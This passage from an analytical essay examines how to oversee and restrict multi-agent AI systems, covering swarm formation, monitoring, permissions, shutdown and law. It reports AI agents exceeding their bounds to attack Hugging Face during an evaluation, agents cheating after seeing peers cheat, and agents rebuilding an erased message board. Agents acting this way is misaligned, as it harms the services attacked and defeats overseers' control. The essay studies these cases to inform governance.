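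This test reflects a disagreement about human groups. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) contrasts Christian List's view of collectives as goal-directed agents with the view that groups have intentions only in an "as if" sense. Overseers don't need to resolve this disagreement. They should treat a swarm as one agent if that helps them predict what it will do next.

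### Do swarms acquire bigger goals?

In August 2026, Anderson argued that rogue swarms, groups of agents that work together without permission, will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. A goal is more ambitious if it takes more resources to achieve, such as computing power or access to other systems. Anderson gives three reasons: formation, drift and selection.

Formation concerns which agents look for help. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck alone, so it has more reason to recruit others. Suppose 100 agents in a group of 1,000 have ambitious goals. If 80% of those and 20% of the rest get stuck, 80 of the 260 stuck agents have ambitious goals, or 31%. Suppose all the agents then become more capable, and the shares that get stuck fall to 50% and 2%. Now 50 of the 68 stuck agents have ambitious goals, or 74%.

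In this example, fewer agents need help as they improve, but those that still do are more likely to have ambitious goals. The argument depends on some agents already having such goals and doesn't explain where they come from. The Hugging Face attack supports only part of the argument. Agents there mostly looked for others after getting stuck, but many were stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were too ambitious.

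Agents' goals could drift if agents sometimes pick up new ones while working together. A more ambitious goal gives an agent more reason to seek influence, so such goals may spread further. Anderson calls this more speculative and concedes that the Hugging Face swarm stayed focused on its evaluation. It is also unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily once we allow for agents trying harder to spread them. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is easy to mitigate for now.

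There is some evidence that bad behaviour can spread among agents. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a DeepMind experiment in which hesitant agents switched to cheating after they saw peers do it, while other agents objected. This suggests that agents can lower one another's standards, but an increase in cheating doesn't necessarily mean that the group has developed more ambitious goals.

If monitoring or chance events wipe out some swarms, selection will tend to favor those that are better hidden and more persistent. Anderson's example is a message board that agents rebuilt after OpenAI erased it, but no goal seems to have survived the erasure. An agent can be persistent without an ambitious goal, since it could spend weeks trying to read one forbidden file.

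Anderson also suggests that records of the incident could enter the training data of future models and make swarms more likely to form, but doesn't expect a large effect.

Even if all three mechanisms work, it doesn't follow that swarms pursue goals no person set. People can set very ambitious goals, as OpenAI did when it put roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's goal from its bounds. An agent can understand the facts, verify who its collaborators are, and still knowingly do something it isn't allowed to do. The Hugging Face agents fit this description, since they broke their bounds to succeed in an evaluation that people had given them.

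### General ability without a single agent

Drexler's main reply is that people can have very capable AI without building a unified agent. In his model, called Comprehensive AI Services, many systems each perform a limited task, such as translation or engineering design, and some of them develop new services. Together they can do almost anything, though no system needs broad goals.

Linking such services doesn't automatically turn them into one agent. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. The cost service ranks them A, B, C, the safety service ranks them B, C, A, and the speed service ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three services rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. An agent that maximised a single score couldn't have the majority's preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself.

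Drexler adds that people can use competition between services as a safeguard, for example by having one service propose plans and another criticise them. A service that performs a fixed function can't negotiate with its critic or adapt to it.

This defeats the claim that linking capable systems must create an agent with goals of its own, but it doesn't rule one out. Drexler calls the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour "a real concern". Groups can also do damage without perfectly consistent preferences, as the Hugging Face agents showed when they attacked despite vetoes and disagreements. Drexler's model fits many of today's agents less well than it fits a translation service, because the agents keep notes, share files and choose their own steps.

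The reply also doesn't help much with de facto autonomy. Lavender and Where's Daddy each had a narrow task, but their combined output could largely determine whom an officer approved for bombing.

### Could organisations choose otherwise?

In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport objects to treating the Hugging Face attack as a natural result of AI progress. Companies choose to connect agents to powerful tools and run them unsupervised for long periods, and Newport argues that they should stop these dangerous experiments. A person working interactively with a model trained in hacking could improve cybersecurity with much less risk.

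One reader objected that agents working for long periods can do things that supervised systems can't, and that approving every request doesn't scale. That makes Newport's alternative harder to carry out, but it doesn't make unsupervised agents unavoidable. Newport's reply therefore succeeds against the claim that systems will inevitably act without approval. It is less useful to a reviewer facing systems that are already autonomous in practice, because reviewers often can't choose their workload.

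Newport also doubts that the agents had goals of their own, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer and may imitate science fiction. That is a good reason not to treat a dramatic quotation as proof of intent, but the agents' actions are evidence too. Another reader pointed out that we can predict much of what the agents did by assuming they believed a scorer would check their methods. Such predictions are useful whether or not the agents believed anything in the way a person does.

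Newport first explained the swarm as one agent dividing its work among others, but added a correction on 1 September because OpenAI had started the agents separately. The correction weakens this mundane explanation, but companies could still have chosen not to run the agents that way.

### Groups that coordinate badly

Many current groups of AI agents are too disorganised to look like a single agent. Anthropic finds that agents work well when they can treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear response, but struggle as long-lasting peers without a hierarchy. This counts against the claim that today's linked systems generally act as single agents with their own goals. It counts less against the same claim about future systems, because newer models did better in several of Anthropic's experiments.

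Bad coordination also doesn't stop a group of AI systems from acting without approval. It may give them more autonomy in practice, because a muddled record is harder for a reviewer to question.

Agents may also act together without coordinating. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do better if they all cooperate but each can gain by betraying the others. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. Although they could communicate, Anthropic treats the simultaneous betrayal as another case of similar models acting alike. Anderson warns that something in a shared environment, such as a file in a company's main code repository, could similarly make many agents misbehave at once.

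## The argument for restricting multi-agent systems

If people can't follow or stop a multi-agent system in time, they have a reason to restrict it, even if it has no goals of its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass an evaluation that people had set, and Maven may have worked as designed before the Minab strike. People could limit the number of agents, what each may do, how they are linked, how fast they act, or what they are used for.

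### How many agents are too many

In September 2026, Davenport called for a ban on large swarms of agents while accepting small groups. Davenport argues that agents behave well only with a human in the loop, and that no person or team could keep track of more than a small group, perhaps fewer than ten.

Besides the Hugging Face attack, Davenport cites break-ins by OpenAI agents at RubyGems (a code-sharing site), a German programming site and several Australian government websites. These incidents show that agents can do damage, but Davenport describes only the RubyGems one as the work of a swarm. A single agent with the same tools might have broken into the other sites.

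The number of agents is a poor measure of danger. Fifty agents that each summarise a public document can do little harm, while one agent with the password to a company's bank account can empty it. The number of agents also doesn't show how much they do. Fifty agents that each take 20 actions an hour take 1,000 in total, while a single agent that retries a failed request 30 times a second, as agents did in one of Anthropic's experiments, makes 108,000 requests in an hour.

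On the other hand, a threshold based on the number of agents is easy to write into law. A speed limit doesn't measure dangerous driving either, but police can enforce it without judging each driver's skill. Running many agents also creates some dangers that running one doesn't, such as many copies of a model making the same mistake at once. And the threshold could trigger extra duties instead of a ban. For example, anyone running more than 100 linked agents might have to name a responsible overseer and prove they can stop the whole group.

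That version would sacrifice much less than a strict limit of ten agents, which would have ruled out the 10,000-agent run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem and the group of 45 agents that found 266 security flaws in open-source software.

Either version would be easy to evade. An owner could split 1,000 agents into 100 groups of ten and let the groups exchange information through a shared file. A law that counted linked groups together would need to define what counts as a link. OpenAI started the Hugging Face agents separately and didn't intend them to communicate, so a ban on deliberate swarms would not have covered them.

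A regulator would also have to know who owns each agent. Reid and colleagues describe Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. One agent can also register under many names (a Sybil attack), so a regulator could overcount agents as easily as undercount them.

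Criminals would ignore a ban. Davenport points to an Anthropic security report on hackers who already direct swarms of agents to investigate targets and write malicious software. A law could still require AI companies to identify customers before providing them with large groups of agents, though this wouldn't stop anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers.

### What each agent may do

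In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue for restricting agents' autonomy rather than the number of agents. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes |
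| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs |

Their main argument concerns the step to the last level. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the last level, the agent can write and run new code, so it can keep adding processes that no developer foresaw and that existing safeguards don't cover.

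Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news articles. They identified 14 values at stake, such as privacy and safety, and judged how the benefits and risks for each change as agents become more autonomous. They found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. This conclusion rests on their judgement, because they did not count how often agents at each level of autonomy caused harm. It is also in tension with their own finding that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and can make accurate agents more efficient.

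They support their conclusion with a false alarm from 1980, when US computers wrongly indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The case supports human judgement, but it equally supports having independent sources of information, because an officer with only one warning system would have had nothing to compare it with.

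The proposal's hardest problem is its definition of full autonomy. According to the table of levels, any agent that writes and runs code is fully autonomous, which includes the coding agents that many programmers use every day. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term for agents that run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". This narrower definition would exempt a coding agent in a secure sandbox, but it also makes the proposal much less controversial, because few people defend agents with no constraints.

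Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they define a fully autonomous system differently, as one that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. An ordinary coding agent would not meet that definition, so a law based on one paper would ban products that a law based on the other would allow.

A ban on fully autonomous agents would also not cover many chains. No component in the supplier-contract chain writes code or decides what to do next, yet the components together send money that the company doesn't owe. Mitchell and colleagues mention that people can combine agents, but their scale rates what a single model controls.

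Defenders of full autonomy say that it would help researchers understand human intelligence. They also argue that artificial general intelligence might help with problems such as hunger and climate change, and that it would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over a system that capable. This reply is at least partly persuasive, because a system can propose a solution to hunger without the power to carry it out.

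Limiting permissions applies the same idea to chains without defining full autonomy. Reid and colleagues suggest that an agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs, and that agents should check their authority again before every important action. In their example, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only when the negotiation began several days earlier, so it agrees a price above the new limit. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented the overspend.

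Tighter permissions can mean more requests for approval, which people may stop reading. Fixed rules avoid this problem when they block a forbidden action without requesting approval. Permissions limit the harm an agent can do, but they don't make its decisions correct. The payment component in the contract chain pays the right supplier, from the right account and within its limit, but it pays before the inspection has taken place.

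### Links and the people who control them

Permissions apply to individual agents, but many failures arise from interactions between agents. Bariach and Law argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026) that making each model well-behaved isn't enough, because safety will depend on the environment agents share.

Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, have made the most detailed attempt to work out who controls multi-agent systems. Their framework, written for the Australian government, sorts these systems into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, much as air traffic controllers in two countries can handle the same flight because both follow international standards. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no common authority.

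The table shows who could apply five of the framework's controls in each tier.

| Control | One organisation | Common rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured handoffs | The owner chooses the form | Members agree on the form and what its fields mean | Each owner can offer a form, but strangers may not use it |
| Narrowed permissions | The owner limits every agent | Each member limits its own agents | Each owner limits its own agents and treats others as untrusted |
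| Limits on reviewer load | The owner slows the agents or adds reviewers | Each member does the same, and the rules can add waiting periods | Each owner can protect only its own reviewers |
| Caps on agent numbers | The owner caps the total | A shared platform can cap the total if it knows who owns each agent | Nobody can cap the total |
| Shutdown that reaches sub-agents | The owner stops them all | Each member stops its own, and the platform can suspend the others | Nobody can stop them all |

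A company can move to a harder tier without noticing. If a customer uses an AI agent to talk to the company's chatbot, the system now includes an agent that the company doesn't govern.

Structured handoffs restrict what can pass along a link. Reid and colleagues consider them among the most valuable controls, but a form can't guarantee that both sides mean the same thing. Two companies might fill in a "deadline" field, one with the date it will send the goods and the other with the date it expects them to arrive. Agreed definitions would help. In the contract chain, a compulsory field for conditions on payment might have led the first component to find the inspection clause. But if it had wrongly entered "none", the form would still have looked complete.

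Owners can also restrict which links exist, for example by letting agents connect only to approved services. Researchers at the security company Zenity Labs showed the risk of unrestricted links by tricking an agent into accepting messages from an attacker's bot through the chat service Telegram. But removing links can do harm too. The analyst's note about the Minab school never reached the planners because two databases were not connected. Builders can often keep the useful part of a link by letting one system warn another but not give it orders.

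A cap on the number of agents makes more sense in this framework than as a universal limit, because an owner can base it on how much its reviewers can check. Five reviewers who take two minutes per action can check 150 actions an hour, which is enough for seven agents that each take 20 actions an hour. If fixed rules can safely handle 95% of those actions, the same reviewers could cover 150 agents. Davenport's limit of about ten would be roughly right in the first case but far too strict in the second.

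Reid and colleagues suggest watching for overload by tracking measures such as how long items have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one and what share of decisions they overrule. An owner might still be reluctant to slow its agents down, since it uses them to save time.

The framework lists possible controls without recommending particular ones. Each organisation decides which are worth adopting, so a careless owner could read the framework and change nothing. It is most useful for showing where even a careful owner would need help. If a failure spreads across several companies' platforms, no single operator can halt it, and it is unclear whether the law would protect an operator that interrupted other companies' business to try.

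### Five seconds in May 2010

Financial markets have already tried slowing down automated systems that react to one another. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Reid and colleagues note that the crash temporarily wiped out roughly $1 trillion in share value and that automated trading contributed to it.

According to the official report by the two US market regulators, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading for five seconds in a widely traded contract that tracks the main US share index. The contract's price had been falling. During the pause, selling pressure partly eased and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

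One recovery isn't enough to show that the pause caused it, but the sequence of events fits the argument for built-in delays. Automated sellers were reacting to falling prices, their sales pushed prices down further, and the pause broke that loop. Five seconds is too short for a person to investigate, so the pause is a precedent for loosening the coupling between systems rather than for human oversight.

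The pause also applied to only one part of the market. Many individual shares continued to fall on other exchanges, and some briefly traded for a penny. Regulators later introduced pauses that stop trading in a share on every US exchange at once. Delaying one component of an AI system may similarly do little if the others keep running.

Reid and colleagues expect AI agents to create such loops outside finance. Suppose one energy supplier cuts its price slightly and thousands of shopping agents switch their users to it on the same day. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all leave for the next supplier. A compulsory wait before each switch would give suppliers time to adjust.

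Delay can defeat the purpose of automation, as in missile defence, where a short wait could lead to deaths. But many other decisions can be delayed with little harm. Holding a $100,000 payment for a day costs about $14 in interest at 5% a year, far less than paying the wrong supplier would. Agents might also learn to stay just below the level that triggers a pause. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping some triggers secret, although that would make it harder for honest users to plan around them.

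### Agents watching agents

An automatic pause needs a trigger, so somebody or something has to monitor the group. In September 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a paper on governing groups of agents that draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who won a Nobel prize for studying how communities manage shared resources. According to Davenport, the researchers adopt the view that whether shared governance can work depends more on ease of monitoring than on anything else. They would have agents monitor one another, but acknowledge that how to do this is an important unsolved problem.

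Davenport agrees that monitoring matters most but rejects the proposed remedy, arguing that people should do the monitoring and that groups of agents should be small enough for them to do it.

Ostrom's work partly supports both sides. Communities have managed fisheries and pastures for generations without a central authority, partly because users could see what their neighbours took. But these communities also had enforceable quotas and penalties that grew with repeated offences. Such penalties do little to deter an agent that can return under a new name. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which groups of language-model agents shared a limited resource, such as a fishery. In most runs the agents quickly exhausted it, even though a sustainable strategy was available.

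An experiment with a vending machine shows that an AI supervisor may help in one place and fail in another. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, which lost money partly because staff talked it into discounts. Anthropic tried again with better models and tools and a second agent as chief executive, and the shop in Anthropic's offices did much better. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the second agent helped, but that agent evidently didn't stop a new group of people from manipulating the shop.

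Davenport is therefore right that adding more agents doesn't solve the problem by itself, especially when the monitors share the weaknesses of the agents they watch. But relying on people alone would rule out any system that does more than people can read, including many harmless ones. Monitoring also doesn't require following everything each agent does. Counting messages could have been enough to raise the alarm about the Hugging Face agents. Software could do the searching, while people test it with planted errors and decide when to stop the group.

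### Uses that require human approval

Another approach restricts only the most dangerous uses of agents. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that an international group of scientists proposed in 2024, which would bar AI systems from improving themselves without explicit human approval and help. The reasoning is that a mistake in self-improvement could affect every later system, however many agents did the work.

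The paper itself notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An engineer can explicitly approve 200 changes a day without reading them. A workable rule would have to specify what the approver must see and how long a review should take, and require planted errors to test whether approvers notice problems.

Restrictions on use are also hard to apply to chained systems, because an early component may have no obvious connection to the final use. A document summariser is not a weapon, but its summary may end up in a targeting file. Lawmakers could hold whoever puts the system to the restricted use responsible for everything that feeds into it.

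### What existing rules reach

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly according to how it is used. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for signs of trouble, resist automation bias, override an output and stop the system. These abilities cover most of what human oversight requires, and the Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias.

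Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't yet apply. In June 2026, the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. To be high-risk, a system generally has to be part of a regulated product or be intended for a use the Act lists, such as education or the administration of justice. The Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes, so it wouldn't cover targeting software built solely for armed forces.

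Whether Article 14 applies to a whole chain depends largely on how it is sold and assembled. If one company sells a complete hiring tool, it has to design all of it so that people can oversee it. If an employer buys the components separately, the program that ranks applicants is high-risk, but the one that extracts text from their scanned documents may be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, even though an extraction error could keep someone from getting the job.

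An employer that assembles the components may take on a provider's duties for the resulting system. But it would then depend on the component makers for information, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in what each party knows. They also find the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems intended to run with little human involvement. The Act is written for systems with clear limits when they go into use, fairly stable risks, and a distinct role for each party. A group of agents that recruits new members during a task may meet none of these conditions.

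US military policy focuses on the weapon. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapon systems with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not necessarily require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review most weapons that could select and attack targets without further human action. The policy exempts some supervised defences against sudden attacks and allows waivers in urgent cases.

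A missile that flies to coordinates a person has approved doesn't fall into that category, even if software put the coordinates on the list. The directive's special review therefore applies mainly to the last part of a targeting chain. It would not ordinarily cover the databases and ranking software that shape an officer's choice, although the Minab strike went wrong well before anyone launched a missile. Other military rules, including the legal duty to verify targets, still apply to the people who use that software.

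The British proposal is broader but much less developed. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The UK will pursue this through its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Its proposed Manchester Compact would ask that people can step in, that incidents are reported, and that independent checkers test whether systems are safe (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

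A duty to report incidents could cover a whole chain, because it would apply to an event rather than a product. A company would have to report a harmful payment whether one component caused it or five did. Safety checks would cover the whole chain only if the checkers tested its components together. The compact is still a proposal, so it doesn't yet require anyone to report incidents or test components together.

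### Where one system ends

Any rule for whole systems has to define what counts as one system. Ownership is the simplest test, but it would split the chain from a doctor's note to an insurer's decision into parts that no one has to examine together. A test based on the designers' intent would leave out agents that find one another, as at Hugging Face. Counting everything that exchanges information as one system would include much of the internet.

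Reid and colleagues add that agents and the links between them can change while a system runs, so a boundary that was accurate during testing may soon be out of date. They raise this as a problem for evaluation, but it is equally a problem for a regulator that licenses a system once and expects it to stay the same.

Lawmakers could instead place duties on whoever takes the action that causes harm. Whoever makes the payment, orders the strike or refuses the claim would have to know which AI components contributed to that action and be able to stop the process. In the contract chain, the company that pays would be responsible for the summary as well as the payment. This works well for chains because they usually have a last step. It works less well for pricing agents that keep prices high by copying one another, since each shop sets only its own price and no single action causes the harm.

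### The cost of going first

Competition gives organisations a reason to avoid even sensible restrictions. Reid and colleagues expect that a company whose agents limit their use of a shared resource will soon lose out to companies whose agents don't. They also warn that fully automated arrangements may be faster and cheaper than those with a human in the loop, while some of the harms, such as people's loss of control over their own lives, hardly appear in a company's accounts.

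A common rule removes much of that disadvantage, because a company loses little by waiting a day if its rivals have to wait too. The UK is taking this approach internationally. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. This keeps British companies from being restricted alone, but it could leave the country waiting for the most reluctant government to agree.

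Some restrictions can be adopted without a treaty because they benefit the companies that adopt them. A shutdown that reaches sub-agents stops forgotten agents from running up bills, and structured handoffs help prevent mistakes such as buying the wrong flights. International agreement matters most for restrictions that make a company lose business to rivals that ignore them, such as strict caps on the number of agents and compulsory delays.
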